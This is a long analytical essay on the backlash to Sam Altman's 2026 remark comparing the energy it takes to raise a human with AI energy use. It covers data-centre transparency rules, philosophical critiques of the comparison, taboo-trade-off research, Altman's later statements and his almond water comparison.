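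The European Union had such a rule. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy and water use every year, and the first reports were due in September 2024. But Article 5 requires officials to keep each data centre's figures confidential, so the public sees only totals for each country and for the EU.

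Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon and Google, had asked for that secrecy. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) showed that both had proposed the same confidentiality article in early 2024 and that the Commission adopted it almost word for word. The Commission replied that confidentiality had always been part of its plan, and its first draft did propose publishing only totals, but the new article also blocked freedom of information requests. Ten legal scholars told the reporters that it might break EU transparency rules. Only 36% of the data centres required to report had done so.

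Under a separate rule in the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must document how much energy a model consumes, or estimate it from the computing used, according to *Energy and resource efficiency*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The law, as reproduced by Better Regulation, requires them to give this documentation to the authorities on request but does not require them to publish it.

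Gizmodo was more accurate about the United States, which had no general federal reporting rule. The federal energy statistics agency, the EIA (2026), launched its first pilot surveys of data centres in late March, a month after the remark, and participation was voluntary.

Some states had little success getting information from data centres. In 2024 the Texas water board surveyed nearly 70 data centres about their water use. State law required them to answer, but only a third did. The maximum fine for ignoring the survey was $500, a negligible amount for a company building a data centre.

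California came close to a stronger rule in 2025, when its legislature passed a bill on reporting water use. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, writing that he was "reluctant to impose rigid reporting requirements" before understanding their effect on businesses and consumers. A bill on energy reporting stalled in the state senate, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Wu (2025), in *Lawmakers Eye 2026 for AI Data Center Bills*, counted the defeat of such bills among the biggest wins for technology companies, which had spent at least $2.5 million on lobbying in the state in six months. New Jersey's governor sent back a bill covering water and energy in October 2025, and the state did not get a reporting law until August 2026.

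None of these rules let a member of the public look up how much energy or water a particular data centre used, so Gizmodo's complaint holds to that extent. Even full publication would not have settled the argument over Altman's 0.34 Wh figure, because a building's electricity use does not show how many questions its computers answered, and only OpenAI could supply that number. People who live near a data centre need the figures for the building, which the EU's confidentiality article withholds.

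In the United States, private contracts often have the same effect. Before a developer reveals its plans, it may ask local officials to sign a nondisclosure agreement, which forbids them to tell residents about the project. NBC News' *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (2025) found that in some places residents could not learn which company was planning to build. AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Data Center Development Deals* counted such agreements in 25 of the 31 Virginia localities with an existing or planned data centre. The institute campaigns against these agreements, but reporters at Wisconsin Watch also found them in four of seven major projects in Wisconsin, and found secrecy in the other three.

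At Abilene, the developers got their first ten turbines approved under minor permits that require no public notice and that Texas normally uses for businesses such as dry cleaners. Omaira Garcia, whose house is about 500 yards from the turbines, told Floodlight that nobody had informed her about the data centre until well after construction began. She learned of the plan for 41 more turbines from Floodlight's reporters.

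## Why the framing of humans as energy costs gave offence

Some of Altman's angriest critics objected to comparing people with AI by their energy use at all, whether or not his numbers were right. Sridhar Vembu and Matt Stoller each made this objection in a sentence or two on X. Over the next few weeks, several essayists gave quite different reasons for it.

### Wong: belief or marketing

In the Atlantic essay that Kritik Bakis reprinted, Matteo Wong inferred that anyone who compares chatbots with people puts the two on equal terms. He saw only two reasons for AI companies to do this. Either they believe their products really are comparable to people, or they think the comparison is good marketing. He called both options "alarming."

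Wong argued that if people who compare training AI to raising a human believe the comparison, they may think they are building a higher power, and can then easily justify treating humans and the planet as collateral damage. In the interview where he made the remark, Altman also said that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, was only a few years away. Wong thought the comparison was deeply misanthropic if it was marketing. OpenAI was reportedly raising money at a valuation of more than $800 billion, and Altman was in effect telling investors that his product was like a child.

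Wong's two options leave out a third, that Altman wanted to win an argument about accounting, which is what most of his answer is about. Wong's step from belief to collateral damage also needs another premise, because someone can think that a machine answers questions as well as a person does without thinking that it matters as much. Calculators have been better than people at arithmetic for decades, and nobody values people less for it. Wong's own example doesn't support that step either. He mentioned that Anthropic studies whether its chatbot Claude can feel distress and lets it end abusive conversations. Wong found this misguided, but it gives software more consideration without giving people less.

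Wong ended his essay by writing that to "train a human" is to live a life, which involves struggling, risking failure and sometimes wandering about in search of wonder and beauty. He complained that generative AI is all about skipping that process. On this view, Altman misdescribed what the 20 years are for, whatever his motives or his beliefs about machines.

### O'Connell: value measured by output

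About a week after the interview, Mark O'Connell took up the remark in a newspaper column, The Irish Times' *Sam Altman’s AI comments reveal a distinctly anti-human world view*. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Altman compares people with AI by the energy they need and the answers they produce.
2. To compare them this way is to measure a person's value by intelligence and productivity.
3. If that is what makes something valuable, resources should go to whatever turns them into the most output.
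4. So if AI is more efficient than people, it makes sense to give resources to AI ahead of people.

O'Connell thinks the conclusion is monstrous and blames the second step. If a human being counts for more than intelligence or productivity, he argued, then calling people obsolete is a category error, meaning it treats one sort of thing as if it were another. A typewriter exists only to do a job, so it becomes obsolete when something else does that job better, but people don't exist for a purpose in that sense.

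Altman compared the energy that people and AI use for one kind of task. He did not say what people are worth, and the comparison does not commit him to any view on that. O'Connell also overstated the claim. He described Altman as saying that people are much less efficient than ChatGPT, when Altman had said that AI had "probably" caught up.

The third step is more realistic than it looks, though, if applied to employers. An employer choosing between a salary and a software subscription compares cost with output, and most people pay for their food and housing out of wages. The employer can make that choice without thinking badly of anyone. O'Connell recognised this, and called the reasoning the inner logic of capitalism in its extreme form. His argument is more convincing as a warning about the labour market than as an account of what Altman thinks.

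O'Connell considered whether Altman was only being provocative. OpenAI burns through capital, he wrote, and needs investors to believe that AI is about to make office workers unnecessary. But he decided that Altman meant what he said. He traced the attitude to transhumanism, the movement to improve or surpass the human body through technology, and to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who called the brain a "meat machine". These links are better evidence of the views around Altman than of his own. O'Connell also conceded that in one sense the argument was "fairly banal", a defence of the energy needed to run a technology that many people think is transformative.

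### Schindele, Kant and the price of a person

In *What a Piece of Work Is a Man*, Schindele, a self-described ordinary person with no public achievements, objected that Altman seemed to think people produce too little for the energy they consume: "So many calories, and so little to show for it!" Schindele argued that people have intrinsic worth and are "ends in ourselves, not means to an end".

That phrase comes from Immanuel Kant, whom Schindele did not name. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant distinguished things that have a price, which can be replaced by something of equal value, from people, who have a dignity above any price and so have no equivalent. He thought people have this dignity because they can work out what is right and act on it, and he concluded that we must never treat anyone merely as a means. The word "merely" matters because a patient who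 uses a doctor to get well does nothing wrong, provided the patient also respects the doctor as someone with purposes of their own. Philosophers still apply these ideas to new technology. Hanna and Kazim, for example, drew their principles for AI ethics from "a broadly Kantian theory of human dignity".

A Kantian might object that people have dignity and no price. Working out what a person's upbringing consumes and yields gives that person a price, so on this view Altman treated people as if they had one.

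The second premise is too strong. The US Department of Agriculture used to publish estimates of the cost of raising a child, including $233,610 for a child born in 2015 to a middle-income married couple. Parents could use the figure to plan a budget, but it did not put a price on the child. Altman proposed comparing answers, and an answer does have a price in Kant's sense, since another equally good answer can replace it.

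His description of growing up is harder to defend on Kant's terms. He mentioned 20 years of life and food only as what it takes "before you get smart", as if childhood were a stage in producing a smart adult. For a Kantian, a six-year-old already matters as much as anyone. One Foot Tsunami's *More Robotic Than the Robots*, a short blog post of 23 February, made the point with a joke about whether Altman realised that "training humans" is "rather the point of our existence".

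Schindele also argued that people are not taking resources that rightly belong to machines, and that the water and electricity "should be for us", since people pay for them. This argument doesn't depend on what Altman believes. If energy systems exist to serve people, then AI is one of the uses people may choose to make of them, and nobody has to justify the food they eat by comparing it with a data centre's energy use. The argument doesn't settle how much electricity AI should get, because ChatGPT's users are people too.

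Schindele's essay offers thin evidence that Altman looks down on ordinary people. When the interviewer raised the worry that "AI is making my kids dumber", Altman replied, "True for some kids," and the audience laughed loudly. Schindele wrote, "This is what they think of us!" Altman's reply was a quick joke about some children, but Schindele's reaction does show how the laughter in the hall could sound to someone watching at home.

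### Brake and Johar on metaphors and units

In *The Metaphor is the Message*, Josh Brake objected to Altman's comparison without accusing him of contempt or of saying anything false. "Metaphors are smugglers," Brake wrote, and he thought this one smuggled in a conclusion. Raising a person takes a lot of time, money and energy, and everyone agrees that it is worth it. If training a model is like raising a person, listeners may feel that it too deserves a large investment, though nobody has given them a reason. Brake replied that two things can need the same resources without being equally valuable.

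Brake saw the same technique elsewhere. Dario Amodei likes to describe powerful AI as "a country of geniuses in a data center", and the word "country" suggests citizens and a government that don't exist. Microsoft's Satya Nadella defended training AI on copyrighted work by comparing it to reading textbooks. Brake pointed out that copyright has never restricted reading, only copying and repackaging. Each executive compared AI to a person when the comparison helped his company.

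Brake quoted the Guardian's shortened version of the remark, which leaves out Altman's proposal to compare one answer with another. Altman did not argue that models deserve money because children do. Still, Brake's account explains how the remark could make AI's energy use seem more acceptable without arguing that it was. One of his readers went further, commenting that by the time people argue over whether the amounts of energy are equal, they have "already accepted the frame". That applies to Altman's opponents too. On Slashdot, both the people who said a brain runs on one burger and those who answered with a chip's power consumption had accepted it.

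In *The Future of Being Human, Quietly Being Defined?*, the designer Indy Johar makes the most careful version of this objection by separating two ideas that people often confuse. Descriptive commensurability means that we can measure two things in the same unit. Normative commensurability means that we may therefore trade one off against the other, as if they were comparable in value. A hospital uses the descriptive kind when it works out what each ward costs. It assumes the normative kind if it then closes the children's ward because the money would produce more elsewhere.

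Johar accepted that Altman's point about accounting "can be coherent", but he worried that it could make people look redundant without anyone having to say that they don't matter. To put people and models in one unit, we have to describe people by the services they can perform. An institution can then ask whether a model performs the same service for less.

Johar called the last move "almost automatic", which goes too far. Employers have compared the cost of workers and machines since the Industrial Revolution, and have often replaced the workers. Over the same period, many countries introduced pensions and public healthcare for people who produce nothing that can be sold. So the comparison tends to affect who gets hired, but societies have kept it from determining who receives basic support.

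Johar proposed putting rights first and using measures of efficiency only within the limits those rights set. A reader reasonably objected that he had asserted this ordering without arguing for it, and asked which rights he meant and whose. Kant's account of dignity would supply an argument, but it would persuade only people who already find Kant convincing.

### Bender, Haslam and the word "dehumanising"

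The linguist Emily Bender had been making a related case for years. In *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of ‘AI’* (2024), she writes that dehumanisation can be a state of mind in which one person fails to see another as fully human, an act that expresses or implies this, or the experience of being seen or treated this way. By "fully human" she means having all human rights, having an inner life and point of view like anyone else's, and being welcome as one's full self.

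One of Bender's examples is the metaphor of the brain as a computer. People who use it also tend to call the computer a brain. She cites the researchers Alexis Baria and Keith Cross, who argued that the metaphor makes the mind look simpler than it is and the computer wiser. Her slides for a lecture on 10 February 2026, ten days before Altman spoke, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"* (Bender, 2026), include a 1985 warning from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. He thought talking about people as if they were machines was even worse than talking about machines as if they were people. He was criticising writers on computer-assisted learning, who in his view had reduced education to something like the training of Pavlov's dog.

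Bender helped coin the phrase "stochastic parrot" for a language model, a program that strings words together by probability without understanding them. People now often ask her how they can know that she isn't one. She has decided not to talk to anyone who won't take her humanity as a starting point. In December 2022, days after ChatGPT came out, Altman joked along the same lines on Twitter: "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". The joke is better evidence of his outlook than anything Wong or O'Connell cited. It suggests he finds it natural to think that minds and language models work alike. But the joke is about how minds work, and he included himself in it.

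Whether the remark was dehumanising depends on the definition. The philosopher David Livingstone Smith, in *Real Dehumanization* (2025), defines dehumanising others as conceiving of them as "less than human creatures". Nothing Altman said comes close to that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a looser approach, in which dehumanising people means treating them in a way that harms or diminishes their humanity. Critics could argue that describing childhood as an energy cost diminishes people's humanity, but they would have to show that a description is a kind of treatment.

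In his 2006 review *Dehumanization*, the psychologist Nick Haslam offered a definition that fits more closely. He distinguished two senses of humanness. The first covers qualities that set humans apart from animals, such as refinement, self-control and higher thought. The second covers what people see as human nature, such as warmth, emotion, curiosity and a will of one's own. People who deny others the first set of qualities liken them to animals, often with disgust, while those who deny others the second liken them to machines, usually with indifference. Haslam called the latter mechanistic dehumanisation, which presents people as cold, rigid, passive and interchangeable.

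Altman's description is odd in light of this distinction, because he gave humanity full credit for intelligence but left out everything on Haslam's other list. He said people had learned to avoid predators and "figure out science", but the child in his 20 years only eats and gets smart, with no mention of parents or friends. AI companies also claim the qualities he did mention for their products. The omission doesn't prove he thinks people lack warmth, because someone answering a question about electricity has little reason to bring it up. But Haslam's account doesn't require malice, and he thought that mechanistic dehumanisation happens in everyday life, with technology as a typical setting.

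A newer term, "LLMorphism", may suit the remark better. In *LLMorphism*, published that May, Capraro (2026) used it for the biased belief that human thought works like a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Valerio Capraro, a psychologist, thinks the belief could spread because chatbots talk like people, which tempts us to conclude that people think like chatbots, and because words such as "prompting" and "training data" are becoming everyday ways to describe thinking. He distinguished it from dehumanisation because it need not involve contempt or any denial of people's worth. Someone can apply it to humanity in general or to themselves, as Altman did in his parrot joke.

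Capraro also accepted that some comparisons are legitimate, since people do predict, imitate and recombine what they have learned. A comparison becomes biased when people treat a partial similarity as a general theory of the mind. Altman's remark about energy does not go that far. One possible harm Capraro listed, much like Johar's, is that once we think of people as producers of output, replacing them may seem justified in principle, and not just cheaper. He acknowledged that nobody yet has direct evidence of how common the belief is or what effects it has.

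### Experiments on taboo trade-offs

No one seems to have run an experiment on Altman's remark, but older research suggests why a comparison can offend people before anyone acts on it. In *Taboo Trade-offs*, Fiske and Tetlock write that people who are asked what their children are worth in money find the question morally offensive as well as confusing.

*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) explains such offence with the idea of a sacred value, which a community treats as infinitely important and refuses to weigh against ordinary goods. Weighing it against them is a taboo trade-off. The paper argues that "to compare is to destroy", because part of being a good parent or friend is refusing to put a figure on the relationship, and a person who starts calculating has already failed at it.

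For their first experiment, they recruited 127 students from campus political groups. The students judged five routine purchases, such as a house or a doctor's care, and nine taboo ones, including votes, body organs and the right to adopt an orphan. On a seven-point scale of moral outrage, the routine purchases averaged 2.68 and the taboo ones 4.48. The taboo purchases outraged liberals, conservatives and socialists. Libertarians hardly reacted, but the study included only 12 of them.

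In the second experiment, on time spent thinking, the researchers gave 228 people a story about a hospital director who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant to save a five-year-old boy or on equipment and salaries. Outrage was highest, at 5.71, when the director thought for a long time and then chose the hospital. It was lowest, at 1.51, when he quickly chose the boy. If he saved the boy only after long thought, outrage was about 3.4, more than double the level when he saved him quickly. In another version, the director had to choose between two sick children, and people thought better of him for taking his time.

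This fits some features of the backlash. Critics on both the left and the right were angry about the comparison, even though it deprived nobody of anything. Altman also said much the same to Forbes India, which may have made things worse because it suggested that he had thought about it.

But these experiments only loosely match Altman's remark. The students were judging sales, and Robert was deciding whether to save a child's life. Altman proposed no exchange, and he was talking about energy, not money. His remark is a taboo trade-off only to listeners who heard it as a proposal to give energy to AI instead of people. Many clearly did, judging by the jokes about killing off humanity to keep the chatbots running. The experiments may therefore explain the anger of people who misunderstood Altman better than the anger of people who understood him.

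Tetlock and colleagues also found that people want to reaffirm a value after seeing someone weigh it. Those who read about Johnny and the money were more willing to volunteer for an organ-donation campaign than those who read about the two children (4.88 versus 4.06 on a seven-point scale). Wong's closing lines about wonder and beauty and Schindele's appeal to value regular people may reflect the same impulse, though many essays end that way.

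### Experiments on comparing people with machines

The closest study to the New Delhi episode, *Leaders' Human–Robot Comparison Behavior and Subordinate Counterproductive Work Behavior* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), examines what happens when managers compare their staff with robots. In an experiment and a field study, employees who faced such comparisons felt more dehumanised, which led to more counterproductive behaviour, meaning conduct that harms the employer. The effect was stronger among people with a high need to feel unique.

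That is evidence that the comparison itself can hurt. However, a boss who compares a worker with a robot knows the worker and may be about to replace them with one. Altman was talking about people in general, to an audience that mostly did not work for him. Even so, a listener whose employer was considering ChatGPT might well have heard the remark as if it came from a manager.

Human Resources Online reported in June 2026 on three experiments with nearly 700 participants, who reacted worse to promotion and performance decisions made by an AI system than to those made by a human manager. The researchers attributed this to employees feeling that the organisation was treating them as functional units. Here too, people seem to mind being reduced to what they produce, although the participants were reacting to career decisions and not to a figure of speech.

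Other researchers have asked whether humanlike AI changes how people see one another. *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* (Dolan, 2025) describes five experiments by Hye-young Kim and Ann McGill. In one, 195 people watched a humanoid robot either dancing or doing parkour. Those who saw it dance thought it had more of a mind and were then more willing to accept harsh treatment of employees, such as replacing their hot meals with shakes. In another, 651 people read about an AI therapist that responds to emotions, an AI that makes medical diagnoses, or a simple program for analysing surveys. Compared with the survey program, only the therapist led participants to rate people as less human.

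If that result holds generally, Altman's remark was the less harmful kind of comparison. He compared people with ChatGPT at answering questions and did not mention feelings, so these experiments give little reason to think he lowered anyone's opinion of humanity. They also measured how people judge others, not whether a comparison offends them.

*Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025), which bears more directly on the offence, reports an experiment in which participants watched a video arguing either that robots could have conscious minds or that they could not. Those told that robots could have minds saw them as a greater threat to human distinctiveness, with an average of 5.06 against 4.08. But they also expected to feel more comfortable in shops and restaurants with robot staff. Blurring the line between people and machines can evidently make people uneasy about their own status without making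 them dislike the machines. Fear for jobs was high in both groups, at 6.35 and 6.09.

### Jobs, fundraising and food

Those job figures suggest that Altman's listeners were already worried. In a survey that the careers site Resume Now released soon after the remark, 63% of workers expected AI to make the workplace feel less human, and 29% named job loss as their biggest fear about AI (Albany CEO, *63% of Workers Say AI Will Make the Workplace Feel Less Human*, 2026). Resume Now makes its money from job-seekers, so the exact numbers should be read with some caution. But a worker who expects to compete with a chatbot has an obvious reason to dislike hearing that it has caught up with humans on energy efficiency.

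OpenAI's fundraising made the remark look worse. Wong and O'Connell both pointed out that Altman had investors to impress. A physiologist giving the same figures in a lecture would not have had that motive. The comparison had already drawn criticism in 2023, when Sasha Luccioni objected to the chart that Yann LeCun had posted. That argument stayed mostly among specialists, which suggests that the speaker and the timing had a lot to do with the size of the 2026 reaction, but less to do with the objection itself.

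Altman also had a reputation for being out of touch. *Sam Altman Is the Oppenheimer of Our Age*, an earlier magazine profile, quoted him calling himself "pretty disconnected from the reality of life for most people". It described him as occasionally tone-deaf, citing his remark that artificial general intelligence was, for him, the equivalent of "a median human that you could hire as a co-worker". People who remembered that remark had some reason to think that he habitually describes people by the work they can do.

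Altman's choice of food as his example added to the offence. Schools, heating and travel account for much more of the energy used to raise and educate a person, but people can drive less or turn down the heating, while everyone has to eat. Mentioning food in a defence of data centres can therefore sound like questioning whether people should eat. One Foot Tsunami filed the remark under "out-of-touch billionaires". Altman would probably not have drawn the same reaction by saying that it takes a lot of energy to run a university.

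### What can be said for Altman

Scientists often measure the energy people use. The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy wrote in *Mothers and Others* (2009) that raising a child to maturity takes about 13 million calories. These are food calories, so the total is about 15 megawatt-hours, close to the energy in Altman's 20 years of food. Hrdy used the figure to argue that mothers could never have managed alone, and that humans evolved to raise children together. Cycling campaigners often compare the energy a cyclist uses per kilometre with a car's. People don't generally take either example as an insult, so measuring people in units of energy is not offensive in itself.

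"Train" is also an ordinary word to use of people. Hospitals train nurses, and the King James Bible has the line "Train up a child in the way he should go". Computer scientists borrowed the word for machines. But people usually train for something in particular, such as nursing or a marathon, and "train a human" leaves out the purpose, which may be why it sounded so strange. Altman's use of "one inference query" for a person answering a question is harder to excuse, because nobody outside computing would describe it that way.

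Altman asked for a like-for-like comparison and did not rank anyone's worth. Johar conceded that the accounting could be coherent, Brake that nothing in it was untrue on its own, and O'Connell that the argument was in one sense banal. Their concessions did little to change how people remembered the remark. In July, Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by Sam Altman*, still presented the remark to TechRadar's readers as equating human and machine intelligence.

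The claims about Altman's beliefs are the weakest part of the criticism. His words do not show that he thinks a chatbot matters as much as a child, or that he wants to divert food or power from people to machines. His parrot joke and his phrase "median human" suggest that he thinks of minds as mechanical and of people in terms of the work they do, but many people who think this way also care about others.

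The complaint about Altman's description of childhood is stronger. People do spend 20 years eating before they are fully educated, but those years are part of their lives, not a preparation for answering questions. Altman did not deny this, but he gave offence by talking as if it had not occurred to him, in front of a laughing audience.

Schindele's point about whom the energy is for is the strongest, because it holds even if Altman was right about everything else. A company that wants to build a power station for its product has to justify the energy use to regulators and to the people who will live beside it, but people do not have to justify the energy that keeps them alive. Altman compared the two as if both needed the same justification. Even if he showed that ChatGPT uses less energy than a person for every question anyone asks it, OpenAI would still have to explain why answering those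 questions was worth the electricity.

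## What Altman and the industry said afterwards, March to December 2026

Altman seems never to have withdrawn or explained the remark, and there is no sign that he repeated it after February. OpenAI had not answered Matteo Wong's questions about it. People kept quoting it. In mid-July, Afifi-Sabet presented it as TechRadar's quote of the day, under a headline that called it "a staunch defense of the cost of AI training". The headline repeated a common misreading from February, since Altman had proposed leaving training out of the comparison.

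Altman could have corrected the remark in any of at least eight interviews he gave between late August and mid-November, several of which were partly about why people dislike AI or data centres. He may still have thought the comparison was right and seen no point in reopening the subject, or someone may have advised him to leave it alone. But he did change how he talked about the people who objected to his industry.

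### Altman's tone from March to August

In New Delhi, Altman had complained about critics who got their numbers wrong. In March, at a US infrastructure summit hosted by the investment company BlackRock, he acknowledged that AI was unpopular in the United States, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼承认民众讨厌数据中心* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal.

According to a criminal complaint, a 20-year-old man threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house early one Friday in April, then drove to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to kill everyone inside. That afternoon Altman wrote on his blog that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified". He also asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics".

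Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* argued that this call for calm was unconvincing. AI executives, including Altman, had spent a decade warning that their technology might end humanity, and OpenAI had lobbied against laws that would have given the public some control over it. The columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, quoted a 2015 post in which Altman wrote that "if humans are no longer the most-fit species, we may go away". That line is closer to what the February critics feared than anything he said in New Delhi, although he wrote it as a warning.

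The April post had little to do with electricity. *Data Center Backlash Has Officially Rattled Sam Altman* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the man accused of the attack had repeatedly warned that AI would exterminate humankind. But a few days before the attack, someone had fired 13 rounds at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who supported a data-centre project, and had left a note that read "no data centers".

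In July Altman said he understood emotionally why people did not want a data centre near their homes. He compared it to a nuclear power station, which he would not much like next door even though he knew it was very safe. The comparison was kinder than the one in February, because it implied that a reasonable person might object. It also implied that the neighbours had nothing real to worry about, which is doubtful, since people near a data centre may have to live with gas turbines or pay more for electricity.

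In an interview that Time published on 26 August, Altman said, "Clearly, people hate data centers—right now, at least" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *‘Clearly, people hate data centers’*, Fortune). ThePrint's *Sam Altman totally gets it* (2026) also quotes him recalling that a few years earlier "every city wanted us to build data centres". He thought the industry could solve the problem by building in less populated areas.

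OpenAI planned to keep building. It expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, and Sachin Katti, the executive in charge of that effort, told Time that "we should have bought a lot more". In the previous year the company had added a Michigan campus of more than a gigawatt, a Georgia project with a contract for 3.2 gigawatts, and an agreement for about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity in southern Ohio. At Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh per message, all of ChatGPT's messages would draw an average of about 50 megawatts, and the Ohio agreement alone is for about 150 times that.

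Building in less populated areas would help with noise and some land disputes. It would do less about electricity bills, since a data centre can raise prices for everyone on the same grid. A small town's water system is also easier to overwhelm than a city's. Osmonbekov also reports that only 8% of the Americans who oppose data centres live near one, so most opponents already live away from them, as Altman was offering.

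### Explaining the benefits badly

Over the same weeks Altman began to say that things had gone wrong because the industry had explained itself badly. He first blamed frightening talk, complaining on a podcast with David Senra, released on 23 August, that many AI developers kept announcing "a 25% chance we're going to destroy the world", while others predicted that half of all jobs would disappear within a year. Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI* has the longer quotation. But he also told Senra that scepticism of rapid change was "probably a good feature of human society", according to the Washington Examiner's *Sam Altman says AI industry has ‘not done a very good job’* (2026).

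On 3 September Altman told Bloomberg Television that the industry had done "a terrible job" of communicating AI's benefits, and that OpenAI had done "a bad job" too. Deccan Chronicle's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Fumbled at Communicating AI Benefits*, which reprints Bloomberg's report, also quotes him as saying that people "rightly get afraid" when they suspect AI's leaders don't want them to have more power and autonomy.

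Altman went furthest on 29 October, in a conversation with Stripe co-founder John Collison, transcribed in Cheeky Pint's *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*. Collison asked whether it was a mistake to train models to be good at hacking. Altman replied that his field had not done "a great job of explaining to people" why the technology's possible downsides were worth it. As he described the public's view, AI companies promise a cure for cancer some day and cheaper goods, but the future they describe sounds like a new industrial revolution in which an ordinary person has no job and no control.

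He was talking about AI in general, not power stations, but this was close to Schindele's objection, which his February answer had not addressed. By October, Altman agreed that someone had to make the case for AI and that nobody had made it well.

Explaining AI's benefits better would not help everywhere. *Sam Altman says AI developers have fumbled at communicating the technology's benefits* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the main obstacle to new data centres in Europe is the grid. In Denmark, projects with a combined demand of about 60 gigawatts are waiting for a connection, while the country's peak demand is 7 gigawatts.

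### "Some bad things"

In early October Altman provoked another backlash with his answer when Brendan Bordelon of Politico asked how his worldview differed from Dario Amodei's. He said the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it.

Sunil (2026), in *Sam Altman says the world should accept ‘some bad things’*, gives the context that the headlines left out. Altman was defending light regulation, not discussing energy, and the bad things he mentioned were hacks, scams and other misuse. He would not try to prevent all misuse if that meant giving up the good that people do with AI. Later in the interview he said he did not accept "the really catastrophic risks", such as a serious loss of control to AI.

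The headline of Common Dreams' *'Freaking Insane'* (2026) gives an idea of the reaction on the left. On the right, Florida's governor Ron DeSantis objected to letting "a handful of tech oligarchs" make such a decision for everyone else. The week before, Florida had asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without guardrails approved by a third party. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of the AI industry, said Altman was "saying the quiet part out loud".

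As in February, a short quotation spread more widely than its qualifications, and Altman again had critics on both left and right. But the October anger is easier to justify, because this time Altman proposed an exchange, which he had not done in New Delhi: some people would suffer harm so that others could benefit. Governments accept trades like this whenever they license a medicine or set a speed limit, so the idea is not outrageous in itself. DeSantis's complaint was about who gets to decide, and Altman's assurance about catastrophic risks doesn't answer it.

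Six weeks later Altman sounded conciliatory again. At a Semafor conference in Menlo Park on 16 November, he said that data centres would get built but that the industry's "engagement with communities is not working for people". Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Acknowledges Public Anger Over Data Centers* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, also quotes him as expressing "a lot of sympathy" for people who don't want one in their community, before adding that "we have a giant country". He proposed the same remedy he had given Time, but he now criticised how companies build data centres as well as how they talk about AI. The elections of 3 November may have contributed to this change.

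### Polls, blocked projects and the midterm elections

Altman was right about the public mood. A Gallup poll released in May found that seven in ten Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed. Gallup asked about local construction, so some of these people may not mind data centres elsewhere. But a Pew survey earlier in the year found that Americans were much more likely to call data centres bad than good for the environment, household energy costs and the quality of life nearby.

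The research group Data Center Watch counted at least 75 projects that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March 2026. They were worth about $130 billion, close to the total for all of 2025. The count includes projects that were only delayed, so companies may still build many of the 75. By July, Osmonbekov reports, local officials in 38 states had proposed more than 120 moratoriums on data-centre development. The midterm elections of 3 November then "dealt a blow to the industry's data center ambitions", according to the AFP report in Deccan Chronicle.

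There is no evidence that Altman's remark caused any of this. He made it more than halfway through the January-to-March quarter, and the campaigns had begun even earlier. Osmonbekov reports that residents worried about power bills, water use, noise and the strain on local infrastructure. They also had some reason to worry about supply, because American electricity consumption grew by about 1.7% a year from 2020 to 2025, after barely growing for 15 years. The federal energy statistics agency names data centres as one of the causes.

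### Thirty-eight thousand queries to an almond

Altman continued to make comparisons. In an episode of the Sources podcast released on 1 September, he told the journalist Alex Heath that he had seen a claim that one ChatGPT query uses as much water as a six-hour shower. He answered that it takes 38,000 queries to use as much water as producing a single Californian almond. He warned that he was "doing this from memory, it might be wrong, but it's close" (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says 38,000 ChatGPT queries use as much water*). He described the figure as "total true water accounting", covering more than one data centre's use.

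The number probably comes from Altman's own blog. Multiplying 38,000 by the 0.000085 gallons per query he published in June 2025 gives 3.2 gallons, or about 12 litres, which is also the average Fulton, Norton and Shilling estimated for a Californian almond in 2019. If the blog is the source, the comparison adds no new information about ChatGPT, and "total" may be wrong, because the June figure seems to cover only the water used for cooling.

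Other published figures lead to very different results. Xylem's industry averages imply that about 0.6 millilitres of water is lost per query, including water lost at power stations and chip factories, so an almond would take as much water as about 20,000 queries. The equivalent would be about 47,000 queries using Google's figure of 0.26 millilitres, and about 270 using the 45 millilitres that Mistral reported per answer.

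The Californian newsroom CalMatters tried to check the claim but could not. Abridged published its article as *Is Sam Altman right that almonds use more water than ChatGPT queries?* (2026). Shaolei Ren, whose estimates were the basis for the bottle-of-water claim, said that the answer depends on where the data centre is, how hot the day is, how the building is cooled and how much reasoning the query needs. "The information we have is so limited," he said. Michael Kiparsky, who directs a water institute at Berkeley, said that California had no published data.

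Ren's more important point was that cooling systems need the most water on the hottest days, and a town has to build pipes and treatment works for those days, however little water the data centre uses over the year. Ren's team estimated that data centres across the United States could need between 697 million and 1.45 billion gallons a day of extra peak capacity. New York City uses about a billion gallons a day. Much of the water for data centres also comes from public systems that treat it for drinking, while almond growers irrigate with untreated water. Dividing annual water use by the number of queries leaves out both peak demand and whether the water was treated.

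Altman also told Heath that a very large modern data centre uses about as much water as an office building does for its sinks and toilets. That may be true of a site with closed-loop cooling, like Abilene, once the system is full, but it isn't true of data centres generally. One study that CalMatters cites put their direct water use at about 17 billion gallons in 2023, three times as much as in 2014.

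X users renamed Altman "Sam Almond" and posted AI-generated pictures of him as a nut. *Sam Altman puts ChatGPT’s water use at 38,000 queries per California almond* (2026), from the small e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks, reports that the most common objection was that an almond is food, but gives no count of the replies. Altman had now defended ChatGPT twice in a year by comparing it with something people eat, and both times he began by rejecting an absurd version of the complaint.

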